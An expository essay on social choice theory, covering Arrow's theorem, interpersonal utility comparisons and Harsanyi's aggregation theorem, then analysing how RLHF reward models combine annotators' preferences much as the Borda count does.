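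Feldman and Serrano (2008), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, prove a simple version of the theorem for two people. They assume that, for some alternatives x, y and z, both people prefer x to y but disagree about how each of these compares with z. For example, person 1 may rank x, y, z, and person 2 may rank z, x, y.

1. By the Pareto condition, x is socially above y.
2. Person 1 prefers both x and y to z, and person 2 prefers z to both. By neutrality, society must treat the two comparisons alike. It cannot call both of them ties, because x and y would then tie as well.
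3. Society therefore takes one person's side against z or for it. By neutrality, it has to take the same person's side whenever the two disagree, so that person is a dictator.

(Feldman and Serrano assume that a change which benefits one person and harms nobody is an improvement, so the dictator also prevails when the other person is indifferent.)

With more people, this argument needs a stronger form of neutrality, under which an alternative cannot lose its place by gaining support. It also needs more disagreement, because majority rule can work well in a particular profile with three people even if some of their opinions differ. Parks assumed so much diversity that three people would need at least 27 alternatives. Feldman and Serrano show that far less diversity is enough, and that Condorcet's profile of three voters and three alternatives has enough.

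Samuelson attacked neutrality, which he called "anything but reasonable", with an example about chocolates. Two people each want as many of 100 chocolates as possible. Suppose person 1 has all of them, and an observer thinks it would be better if person 2 had one. Person 1 prefers the original division and person 2 prefers the new one, so the observer has sided with person 2. Neutrality requires the observer to side with person 2 whenever the two disagree about a division, so the best division gives person 2 all 100 chocolates.

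Feldman and Serrano reply that society could have called the first two divisions equally good. By neutrality, all divisions would then be equally good, which they describe as perfectly logical. This works only if no chocolate can be wasted. Suppose two chocolates might melt, leaving each person with 49. Both people prefer 50 each to 49 each, but they disagree about how each of these outcomes compares with person 1 having all 100. Their theorem requires this kind of disagreement, so a neutral society must have a dictator.

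They also defend neutrality on the grounds that majority voting satisfies it, as does any other procedure that counts who prefers what without weighing how strongly. That is a good reason to accept neutrality for an election, where the ballots show only who prefers what, but a weak reason to impose it on an observer who can see how many chocolates each person has.

Neutrality also excludes direct terms. If two people disagree about a forest and disagree in the same way about a quarry, the social ranking must follow the same person's preference both times, even if forests count in their own right. The single-profile versions of the theorem assume neutrality, so they already assume that goods do not count in their own right and provide no independent argument against a direct term.

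Dictatorship also means less when there is only one profile. If three of the five members of a committee have identical preferences, majority rule makes each of the three a dictator. Anyone who is indifferent between all the alternatives also counts as a dictator. Feldman and Serrano call such dictators innocuous. Their conditions on diversity exclude the case where everybody agrees, and they point out that the same rule could be unacceptable for a society with other preferences. That point depends on comparing profiles, which Little and Samuelson considered irrelevant.

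A textbook chapter, *Social Welfare Orderings*, derives dictatorship differently, from welfarism, Weak Pareto and the assumption that utilities are ordinal and not comparable between people. On this approach, replacing one person's utilities with any others in the same order must leave the ranking of utility lists unchanged. Bergson and Samuelson did not require this. Their W changes along with the utility numbers, so they could keep the same ranking of states without a dictator.

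Fleurbaey and Mongin criticise Samuelson's arguments as well as those of his opponents, but they agree with him that the controversy left welfare economics untouched. The same defence protects a forest term in a function for one actual population, although the term still conflicts with Weak Pareto. The defence doesn't help someone who wants a rule that covers every possible population and uses only people's rankings.

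## What makes it possible to combine preferences after all?

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only people's rankings and must work for every profile. A rule can avoid the theorem's impossibility result if it uses more information about people's utilities, or if people's preferences have enough in common to prevent cycles.

### Four kinds of information about utility

Suppose two villagers have the following utilities for three uses of a piece of land.

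| | Forest | Pasture | Quarry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villager 1 | 1 | 9 | 16 |
| Villager 2 | 36 | 25 | 4 |
| Total | 37 | 34 | 20 |
| Lower of the two | 1 | 9 | 4 |

The forest has the highest total, but the worse-off villager does best with the pasture. Whether either fact is meaningful depends on what the numbers measure. Each kind of information stays the same under certain changes to the numbers, so a rule that uses only that information must give the same social ranking before and after any such change.

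| Information | Changes that preserve it | A statement that stays true |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings only | Any increasing function, which may differ from person to person | Villager 1 prefers the pasture to the forest |
| Differences within a person | Ui becomes ai + bi Ui, with bi > 0 | Villager 1 gains more from forest to pasture (8) than from pasture to quarry (7) |
| Levels between people | Any increasing function, the same for everyone | With the forest, villager 1 is worse off than villager 2 |
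| Gains between people | Ui becomes ai + b Ui, with the same b > 0 for everyone | From pasture to forest, villager 2 gains more (11) than villager 1 loses (8) |

Taking the square root of every utility preserves all comparisons of levels. The worse-off villager still does best with the pasture, but the pasture now also has the highest total, 8 compared with 7 for the forest. A rule that relies only on levels therefore cannot use totals. Adding 40 to each of villager 1's utilities preserves all comparisons of gains. The forest still has the highest total, but the worse-off villager now also does best with the forest, with a utility of 36. A rule that relies only on gains therefore cannot give priority to the worst-off.

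### Why differences within a person do not help

Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds if we know the relative sizes of each person's gains and losses but cannot compare them between people. d'Aspremont gives a short proof for welfarist rules. Villager 1's utility is 1 with the forest and 9 with the pasture. An increasing function can turn these into any two numbers in the same order, such as 3 and 4. A linear formula can always do the same, because a straight line passes through any two points. Here the formula is 3 + (U − 1)/8. So if changes of the form ai + bi Ui never affect a rule's results, no increasing change can affect how it ranks two options, and the result can depend only on each person's ranking.

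Villager 1's gain of 8 is large or small only compared with another of her gains, such as the 7 from pasture to quarry. Under independence, the rule cannot use the quarry to compare the forest with the pasture, so the extra information has no effect.

### Levels lead to the worst-off, gains to the sum

Maximin ranks states by the utility of the worst-off person alone, so it lacks leximin's way of breaking ties.

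One way to derive both rules is to use an equity condition from the economist Peter Hammond. Under this condition, a change never makes society worse if it helps the worse-off of two people and harms the better-off one, without reversing their positions or affecting anyone else. Together with Weak Pareto, the condition settles the choice between forest and pasture.

1. Compare the forest, with utilities (1, 36), to an imaginary state with utilities (2, 3). The worse-off villager gains 1, and the other loses 33 but is still better off. By Hammond's condition, the imaginary state is at least as good as the forest.
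2. Both villagers are better off with the pasture, at (9, 25), than in the imaginary state. By Weak Pareto, the pasture is better.
3. By transitivity, the pasture is better than the forest.

With two people, the argument works whenever the worst-off person has more utility in one state than in the other. Continuity then implies that two states tie if the worst-off person has the same utility in both, which gives maximin. Leximin follows for any number of people if we replace continuity with anonymity and strong Pareto. Strong Pareto counts a change as an improvement if someone gains and nobody loses.

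Hammond's condition is very demanding, since it lets a gain of 1 outweigh a loss of 33. But if only levels are comparable, nobody can object that the loss is larger, because the sizes of gains and losses then have no meaning. d'Aspremont also shows that if a rule relies only on levels and satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto, one *position* always decides, such as that of the worst-off or the second worst-off. If the rule also satisfies separability, it must be either leximin or its reverse, leximax, which starts with the best-off person.

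Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977 that when gains are comparable, the sum of utilities is the only rule that satisfies anonymity and a Pareto condition. Blackorby and colleagues' proof of a stronger version can be applied to the same two options.

1. Compare the forest, at (1, 36), with an imaginary state at (11, 26), which has the same total.
2. Subtract 1 from villager 1's utility in both states and 26 from villager 2's. The utilities become (0, 10) and (10, 0), and all gains stay the same, so the social ranking of the two states must stay the same too.
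3. By anonymity, (0, 10) and (10, 0) tie. The imaginary state is therefore as good as the forest.
4. Both villagers are better off in the imaginary state than with the pasture, at (9, 25). By Weak Pareto and transitivity, the forest is better than the pasture.

Leximin and the sum both satisfy strong Pareto, anonymity and separability. d'Aspremont finds it "disturbing" that the kind of utility information alone can explain the difference between them. A disagreement about how much priority the worst-off deserve would then become a disagreement about measurement, even though disliking inequality doesn't make utility levels comparable or gains meaningless.

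If both levels and gains are comparable, mixed rules are possible too. Kevin Roberts's example adds (1 − α) times the average utility to α times the lowest. For the two villagers, this rule ranks the pasture above the forest once α exceeds about 0.16. With three or more people, requiring separability and continuity excludes such mixtures and again leaves only the sum.

The forest function requires a fixed unit of utility for its 3z term, as well as comparable gains. Adding a constant to one person's utilities doesn't change how the function ranks states, because it changes every state's score by the same amount.

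### Harsanyi's argument from risk

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi derived a weighted sum of utilities from the way people choose under risk. A lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. A person follows expected utility if we can assign numbers to outcomes so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average. These numbers are called her von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. If villager 1's numbers are of this kind, she values a coin toss between forest and quarry at 8.5, so she prefers the pasture, which she values at 9.

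Suppose that each individual follows expected utility and that society does too. Suppose also that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is. Harsanyi's theorem is that social utility then has the form

V = γ1U1 + ... + γnUn + δ,

where γ1 to γn are weights and δ is a constant. The reasoning has three steps.

1. By the indifference condition, lotteries that give everyone the same expected utilities have the same social value. The social value is therefore a function W of the list of individual expected utilities.
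2. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is the average of her expected utilities in the two. The social value is also the average of the two social values. The same holds for other odds, with a weighted average.
3. So W turns averages of lists into averages of values. Only a weighted sum plus a constant does this.

Blackorby and colleagues note that some weights may be zero or negative unless we add a stronger Pareto condition. The theorem also does not show how much each person should count, because if we multiply villager 1's utilities by 10 and divide her weight by 10, the social ranking stays the same.

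A sum with a direct term, U1 + ... + Un + g(z), is also compatible with expected utility, because it assigns one number to each outcome and we can average those numbers. But it violates the indifference condition. In the forest example, both people have 10 whether or not the forest stands, so they are indifferent between a lottery that saves it with probability one half and losing it for certain. The forest function values the lottery at 10 + 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 21.5 and the certain loss at 20.

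We can weaken the condition so that it applies only when both lotteries also give each value of z the same probability. If z has finitely many possible values, Harsanyi's theorem then leads to a weighted sum of utilities plus g(z). This is because we can treat each value of z as an extra person whose utility is 1 if z takes that value and 0 otherwise. These extra people are all indifferent between two lotteries exactly when z has the same probabilities in both, so the theorem applies to the enlarged population, and the weights of the extra people are the values of g. A defender of the forest can therefore accept most of Harsanyi's argument, but could not rank outcomes by adding the forest's value to the utility of the worst-off person, because the utility of the worst-off person is not a weighted sum of everyone's utilities.

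### Fair chances and equal results

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that society need not follow expected utility. Suppose two children want the only open place at a school, which is worth 1 to whoever gets it, and society is indifferent about which child that is. Under expected utility, tossing a coin is then just as good as giving the place to either child directly. Diamond thought the coin toss was better, because it gives both children a chance.

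Blackorby and colleagues reply that a prospect's expected utility differs from a person's actual well-being, which they think may matter more. After the toss, one child has the place and the other doesn't, as if the school had chosen directly. One could also keep expected utility by treating the fair draw as part of the outcome and valuing it through g(z). Fairness then counts directly, so the original indifference condition fails unless the children themselves care how the school chooses.

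Aversion to inequality raises a different problem. Suppose one coin-toss lottery gives a place to one of the two children, and another gives places to both or neither. Each child has a one-half chance of a place in either lottery, so the sum of expected utilities is the same. Someone who dislikes unequal results prefers the second lottery. If she still prefers it when a place is worth slightly more in the first, she goes against the preference of both children. Greaves observes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject Pareto conditions for lotteries.

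### Does Harsanyi add up well-being?

Sen objected that Harsanyi's numbers describe how people choose between lotteries and need not measure how well off those people are. He called the result "primarily a representation theorem", and the economist John Weymark developed the objection in 1991. Suppose the numbers in the villagers' table come from their choices between lotteries, but each villager's true well-being is the square root of the number shown. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum favours the forest by 37 to 34, but total well-being is higher with the pasture, by 8 to 7. Harsanyi's rule would then add up the *squares* of people's well-being, which favours those already well off.

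Greaves replies that before decision theory the word "well-being" had no settled numerical scale, so Harsanyi was free to choose one. She calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". Her reply is convincing only if nothing else determines the scale. If people can tell which of two gains in their own lives is larger without thinking about lotteries, the square-root scale could be the right one.

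Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, start instead from an observer who already ranks risk-free outcomes by total well-being. They assume that she can extend this ranking to lotteries while meeting Harsanyi's conditions, and prove that the well-being scale and the lottery scale must then agree. The square-root example shows why.

- By total well-being, (1, 6) ties with (2, 5), and (6, 1) ties with (5, 2).
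- By Harsanyi's theorem, the observer must value each outcome by a weighted sum of squares.
- The first tie requires γ1 + 36γ2 = 4γ1 + 25γ2, which simplifies to 3γ1 = 11γ2. The second requires 3γ2 = 11γ1. No positive weights satisfy both equations.

Anyone who accepts Harsanyi's conditions must therefore add up well-being, though possibly with unequal weights. But the argument depends on accepting those conditions for lotteries, and a utilitarian who thinks that people's caution about risk has nothing to do with their well-being could refuse. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, considers another defence of Harsanyi, by the philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse. He agrees that it draws on a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but does not find it normatively convincing.

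### When preferences share an order

Majority rule works without utility numbers if people's preferences are similar enough. Suppose five villagers vote on how many hectares to keep as forest, and their ideal amounts are 10, 20, 40, 70 and 90. Each villager prefers the closer of any two amounts on the same side of her ideal. Such preferences are called single-peaked, and the economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median voter's ideal, here 40, then beats every other amount in a majority vote. The villagers with ideals of 40, 70 and 90 prefer 40 hectares to anything smaller, and those with ideals of 10, 20 and 40 prefer it to anything larger.

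If the number of voters is odd and nobody ranks two amounts equally, majority rule also ranks all the other amounts without cycles. Nobody ranks the middle of any three amounts last, so anyone who prefers the smallest to the middle one must also prefer it to the largest. A majority that prefers the smallest to the middle one therefore prefers the smallest to the largest. Likewise, a majority that prefers the largest to the middle one also prefers the largest to the smallest, so no cycle can arise. The options of Condorcet's three villagers can't be ordered this way, because each option was somebody's last choice.

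The median voter is not a dictator, because if the villager who wants 40 hectares wanted 80 instead, the median would become 70, and 70 would win. Majority rule still ignores how strongly people feel. If gains can be compared across villagers and each villager's utility falls with the square of the distance from her ideal, total utility is highest at the average of the ideals, which is 46.

The result usually fails when options differ in more than one respect. Suppose three villagers choose how many hectares to use for forest and how many for an orchard. Each prefers plans closer to her ideal, and the table shows the distances.

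| Plan (forest, orchard) | Villager 1, ideal (0, 0) | Villager 2, ideal (10, 0) | Villager 3, ideal (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| (5, 5) | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| (4, 0) | 4 | 6 | 10.8 |

Villagers 2 and 3 prefer (5, 5) to (0, 0), villagers 1 and 2 prefer (4, 0) to (5, 5), and villagers 1 and 3 prefer (0, 0) to (4, 0), so the majority preferences form a cycle. The median is 0 hectares on each question separately, but a majority would rather have 5 hectares of each.

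On a line, any move away from the median takes the plan further from the ideals of a majority. On a plane, the plan can move in many more directions, and one of them usually brings it closer to the ideals of a majority. The only exception is a plan that the ideals balance around, as they would if villager 1 wanted (5, 5). Decisions about public goods rarely have this balance, because a budget covers forests, schools and hospitals at once.

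### Where could comparisons between people come from?

Arrow discussed judgements of extended sympathy, such as "it is better to be villager 2 with the pasture than villager 1 with the forest". Such judgements compare levels of welfare, so they are enough for maximin. But observers may disagree about them. According to d'Aspremont, Elisha Pazner showed that if we combine the observers' rankings under conditions like Arrow's, one observer becomes a dictator.

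Harsanyi thought that well-informed observers would agree. His observer imagines having an equal chance of being each person, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances. An observer who mildly prefers fish to meat would then give due weight to another person's strong distaste for fish. Harsanyi argued that the same psychological laws govern everybody, so differences in biology, life history and circumstances explain why people's preferences differ. Observers can therefore draw on the same facts, but knowing what caused two people's tastes does not by itself show whose gain is larger.

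Other economists have looked for something to measure. In 1952, Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz proposed counting the smallest differences that a person can notice between options. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected with an example of two voters and a hundred candidates, only two of whom are available. One voter notices 99 steps between those two. The other divides all the candidates into those for and those against a single cause, so he notices only one step. Counting steps would give the first voter her way, although the second may care more.

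Surveys that ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10 measure both levels and gains of well-being, if everyone uses the scale in the same way. But a cheerful person and a demanding person may rate equally good lives differently, and ratings may not reflect a loss of health that people have adapted to. d'Aspremont points out that comparing one person's utility at different times is about as difficult in practice as comparing the utilities of two people.

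Comparisons can also rest on an ethical convention. Rawls's index of primary goods is such a convention, because he wants citizens to agree on it rather than discover it. Blackorby and colleagues suggest agreeing on two reference points for each person, such as 0 for a life that is neither good nor bad for that person and 1 for an excellent life. If someone's own scale puts these at 20 and 60, a life at 50 counts as (50 − 20)/(60 − 20) = 0.75. If differences on each person's own scale are meaningful, this makes both levels and gains comparable between people. The convention assumes, as an attractive moral principle rather than a measurement, that an excellent life counts equally whoever lives it.

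A convention that needs less information sets each person's best available option at 1 and her worst at 0. With the villagers' original utilities, the pasture scores about 0.53 for villager 1 and 0.66 for villager 2, for a total of 1.19. The forest and the quarry each total 1, so the pasture wins. But if the quarry is no longer available, the forest and the pasture tie at 1. The convention therefore violates independence, as the Borda count does.

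## Which voting rule is built into learning from human feedback?

Developers of AI chatbots also have to combine the preferences of people who disagree. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that first learns to imitate a huge amount of human writing. Developers then train it on people's judgements of its answers, most often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This procedure turns many people's preferences into one ranking of possible answers, which under ideal conditions is the same ranking that the Borda count would give.

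### From comparisons to a score

RLHF has three steps.

1. Annotators each see a prompt, such as a user's question, together with two responses, and pick the response they prefer.
2. The developer fits a reward model, a second program that gives every response a score r, so that the scores predict the annotators' choices as well as possible.
3. The developer trains the language model to give responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour.

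The second step normally uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that an annotator picks A is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if A leads by one point and to 88 per cent if A leads by two. Each choice of A over B adds minus the logarithm of this probability to the total loss. The developer looks for the scores that minimise this total.

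The reward model combines many people's judgements into one score. It receives the prompt and the response but not the identity of the annotator, so if one annotator picks A and another picks B, the formula treats them as one person who sometimes picks A and sometimes B. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the fitted scores as the utility function of a "mythical user". Some developers use direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It relies on the same formula and is equivalent to RLHF in the paper's analysis.

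### Why the fitted ranking is the Borda ranking

Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. The annotators compare every pair equally often. The table gives each response's win rate against the others and its best-fitting score, with C's score set at 0.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Sum of win rates | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
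| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1 | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 | 0 |

B gets the highest score, although 60 per cent of annotators put A first. If the developer raises B's score slightly, the total loss changes in proportion to the sum of B's predicted win rates minus the sum of its actual win rates. At the best fit, no small change reduces the loss, so these two sums must be equal for every response. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so its sum is higher too. The scores therefore rank the responses by the sum of their actual win rates, as the Borda count does.

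*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved this for RLHF, assuming unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying mathematics to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 article on tournament results.

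The fitted scores imply that B beats A 58 per cent of the time, when in fact only 40 per cent of annotators prefer it. The third step of RLHF can greatly enlarge such an error. If training reaches its theoretical optimum, the new probability of each response is proportional to

old probability × e^(r/λ),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. If the original model gave A, B and C equally often and λ is 0.1, B's lead of about 0.305 makes it 21 times as likely as A. The chatbot then answers with B more than 95 per cent of the time.

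B may still be a good answer, since nobody ranks it last, whereas 40 per cent of annotators rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable options, and that critics complain it rewards bland ones. The annotators' choices don't show whether A or B has the higher total utility. B does if the larger group likes it almost as much as A, but A may if that group finds B almost as bad as C.

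### Which pairs people compare

If annotators never see C, A gets the higher score because it wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with B. Pairs that annotators see more often have more influence on the total loss. In this example, A and B tie when annotators compare them with each other exactly twice as often as they compare either with C, and A wins when that ratio is higher. The developer's choice of pairs can therefore decide the result even though no annotator changes their mind.

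C can have this effect even if it is only a clumsy paraphrase of B. Everyone ranks it directly below B, so including it gives B extra wins. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular problem for language models, which produce many versions of the same answer. The number of versions among the comparisons depends largely on how the developer generates and filters responses. Procaccia and colleagues proved in 2025 that standard reward learning is sensitive to such near-copies.

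The same formula ranks language models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Gölz and colleagues warn that the leaderboard's ranking is highly sensitive to which models are paired, because the site shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

Developers can also change the voting rule when they prepare the data. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems replace the annotators' split votes with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. This turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. In the example, A wins both of its contests, so it comes first.

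Annotators could also influence the result by misreporting their preferences. Under the Borda count, A's supporters gain by pretending to prefer C to B, because this lowers B's total. If more than a third of them do so, B's total falls below 1.2 and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive, although to exploit it an annotator would have to know roughly how others vote and which pairs they see.

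### How much utility can this lose?

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps American students apply to university. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for students with low incomes. Suppose that 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of utility from an answer that mentions the grants, while the other 20 per cent gain 10. The average user gains 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but the answer loses 80 per cent of its comparisons with one that leaves the grants out.

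If poorer students gained only 1, the average user would lose 0.6, and the comparisons would be the same. Without further assumptions, no method that uses only such comparisons can always find the answer with the highest average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the usual fit does rank responses by average utility when people's deviations from the average follow the same random pattern for every response. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because opinions about the grants differ much more than opinions about, say, an answer's length.

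The data used to train a reward model may omit the standard annotators judged by, just as it may omit who they were. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They then tested reward models on prompts that trick chatbots into giving harmful answers.

| Training data | Harmful answer scored above the safe one | Agreement with annotators on helpfulness |
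|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model is a compromise that nobody explicitly chose. It kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but still ranked the harmful answer higher in a quarter of cases.

Gölz and colleagues measure how much average utility a training method can lose. They define the method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility a language model could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. Each user assigns responses utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses between two responses according to a Bradley–Terry formula, in which a parameter β multiplies the difference between that user's utilities for them. At β = 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3 per cent of the time.

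If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2 when there are many responses. Suppose that β is 5 and that about 2.5 per cent of users value one response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining users value it at 0 and the others at 0.01. Every response then wins about half of its comparisons, so they all look equally good, yet the first response has about two and a half times the average utility of any other.

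RLHF does worse than this limit. If there is no restriction on how far the language model can move from its original behaviour, the distortion of RLHF is at least about β when β is large, and at most about β²/4. At β = 5, the upper bound is 6.4. If the model's movement is restricted, the worst-case distortion grows exponentially with β, and it can be unbounded, depending on which pairs the developer picks.

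A variant of one of their examples shows how this happens. β is still 5, 97 per cent of users value responses a, b and c at 0.2, 0 and 1, and the other 3 per cent value them at 0, 1 and 0. In a direct comparison, a beats b 71 per cent of the time. But b beats c slightly more often than a does, 3.6 per cent of the time against 3.2, because the minority strongly prefers b to c. If annotators compare a and b with c a thousand times as often as with each other, the fit ranks b above a. This would do no harm if the chatbot could answer with c, but if the original model almost never gives c and the limit prevents it from learning to, the training makes it choose b, which has an average utility of 0.03, over a, which has 0.19.

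These are worst cases, so we cannot infer from them how much utility existing chatbots lose. The last example also requires a large mismatch between the responses annotators compare and those the original model gives. Gölz and colleagues do not know whether the loss can still be exponential when the two match.

### Unanimous preferences that the score reverses

The Borda count satisfies Weak Pareto, and so does the ideal version of reward learning. A real reward model's scores cannot be set separately, because the model computes them all from features of the responses. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied linear reward models, which score each response by a weighted sum of its features. They proved that the Bradley–Terry fit, and a large family of similar fits, can rank a response above one that every annotator prefers to it.

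Their example has two features, which we can call detail and courtesy. Sixty per cent of the annotators like both equally. The rest dislike detail and do not care about courtesy.

| Response | Detail | Courtesy | First group's utility | Second group's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The groups rank the responses in opposite orders, so every comparison splits 60 to 40, and the best fit puts b's score halfway between those of a and c. But a has one more unit of detail than b, while b has one more unit each of detail and courtesy than c. The two gaps in score can be equal only if courtesy has no weight.

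Now add a response d with a detail of −0.01 and a courtesy of 0.03. Both groups prefer d to c, by 0.02 and 0.01. The reward model scores d below c, because d is slightly less detailed and courtesy hardly counts. (Ge and colleagues also add near-copies of a and b, so that the new comparisons barely change the weights.)

The same fits also violate pairwise majority consistency. This condition requires the fitted scores to follow the majority ranking whenever the majority preferences have no cycles and the reward model can express that ranking. The Borda count violates it even with unrestricted scores. In the example with A, B and C, majorities prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, but B gets the highest score.

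Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that Weak Pareto can still fail with more powerful reward models whose score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a simple neural network of fixed width with bounded weights. They explain that disagreement between annotators keeps the weights small, and fitting the model puts this limited weight on the features that matter in the most common comparisons or in those between very different responses. The model can then contradict a unanimous preference that depends on another feature.

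These proofs show that a reversal is possible but not that it is common. Halpern and colleagues accept that perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice, and they note that many developers also adjust the features during training, which the linear model leaves out. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) also reports a different linear fitting method with fewer violations of both conditions.

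### Do finer distinctions help?

A reward model can only give two responses different scores if its features distinguish them. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, examine what happens as the features become more detailed. They define excess loss as the gap between the reward model's loss and the lowest loss possible with full knowledge of the annotators' win rates, and show that it is the sum of two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same. The agreement cost arises because no set of scores can match all the win rates that the features reveal.

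The cycle among Condorcet's three villagers illustrates both parts. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts a two-thirds majority only when one option's score exceeds the other's by ln 2, or about 0.69. To match all three majorities, the forest would have to lead the pasture by that much, the pasture the quarry, and the quarry the forest, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50 per cent for every pair. All of the excess loss is then agreement cost.

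If the features are the same for the forest and the quarry, the two merge into one option and the conflict no longer shows in the data. On average, the pasture wins half of its comparisons with the merged option. Giving the pasture and the merged option equal scores fits this perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero. But the predictions are no more accurate than before, and all of the excess loss is now embedding loss.

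Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the excess loss with one term for each part. As the features become more detailed, the first term cannot rise, while a lower bound on the second cannot fall. In experiments with simulated data and people's ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Dong and colleagues conclude that the impossibility results of social choice become a tradeoff once the features can vary.

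A reward model with finer features can give the same scores as a coarser one, so if nothing else restricts its scores, its best possible fit is at least as good. If the fit is best at an intermediate level of detail, the cause must therefore be restrictions on the scores or the way the training works. Coarse features also don't settle disagreements. Villagers who disagree about whether they want a forest or a quarry still disagree when the reward model cannot distinguish the two.

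### How far does Arrow's theorem apply?

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF. In his model, each annotator ranks the same fixed set of outputs, and a voting rule combines the rankings. He concluded that no unique voting rule allows developers to train AI systems while treating all annotators equally.

Arrow's theorem does apply in that setting, but the ideal version of RLHF gives up independence, as any Borda count does. Each annotator's ranking still has the same weight, so the theorem does not make equal treatment impossible. Arguing that a chatbot needs only a best answer, not a full ranking, would not help much either. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a similar theorem holds for rules that pick a single winner.

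Training differs from an election in ways that make the theorem less relevant. An election lists every candidate on the ballot, but a language model can give a practically unlimited number of responses, and Halpern and colleagues stress that annotators compare only a few of them. The reward model has to generalise from these comparisons, made by a small group of annotators, to other responses, new prompts and all users.

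Arrow's independence condition is hard to defend as a requirement here. If nobody has compared two responses, the reward model can rank them only by using judgements about other responses, and learning from similar cases is its whole purpose. We can still object to the influence of a redundant paraphrase without insisting on independence in full, because the paraphrase adds no new information about what people want.

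The theorem also assumes that the rule uses only rankings. When people choose with some randomness, their choices also carry information about how strong their preferences are, because a person who strongly prefers A will pick B by mistake less often. Gölz and colleagues note that many repeated choices by one person would reveal that person's utilities, up to a constant. Pooling one or two choices from each of many people loses most of this information, but enough remains to support their limits on the loss of utility.

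Halpern and colleagues add that the trained language model's behaviour is what matters in the end. A reward model could satisfy every condition social choice theorists have proposed and still produce a chatbot that violates some of them, because the penalty and the language model's original behaviour also affect the chatbot's answers.

Mishra drew a second conclusion from Sen's theorem on individual rights, which the example of the two friends and the film illustrated. He argued that no system trained democratically by RLHF can respect every user's private preferences, and that any such system will be misaligned with every user in some respect. Sen's theorem is weaker than that, since it shows only that rights and Weak Pareto conflict for *some* profile of preferences.

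Mishra's example does not produce the conflict. Two annotators rank three statements about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it is not (2), and that the matter is complicated (3). The first annotator ranks them 3, 1, 2 and the second ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra assigns rights that require 3 to rank above 1 and 2 to rank above 3. The social ranking 2, 3, 1 respects both rights and the annotators' only shared preference, 3 over 1. It is also unclear why either annotator should have a right over what a chatbot says to everybody else.

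Mishra's practical advice is sounder than his reading of the theorems. He wanted developers to disclose the voting rule behind each model, which companies such as OpenAI were not doing in 2023. The later results support disclosure but show that naming the rule would not be enough. An outsider who knew only that a developer used the Bradley–Terry formula could not tell whether A or B would win in the example. They would also need to know which pairs the annotators compared and whether the developer had replaced split votes with the majority's choice.

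## How else can training combine feedback, and where do fixed principles enter?

Standard RLHF ranks answers roughly as the Borda count would, but researchers have built training methods around several other rules, most of which give majorities more power. These methods use only annotators' preferences. Developers also train chatbots on written principles, which can favour one answer over another that every annotator prefers.

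### Letting answers compete

A maximal lottery gives each option a probability instead of picking a winner. Germain Kreweras described the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984. The margin of x over y is the share of people who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. To compare two lotteries, we average the margin over random draws of one option from each. A lottery is maximal if no other lottery has a positive average margin over it.

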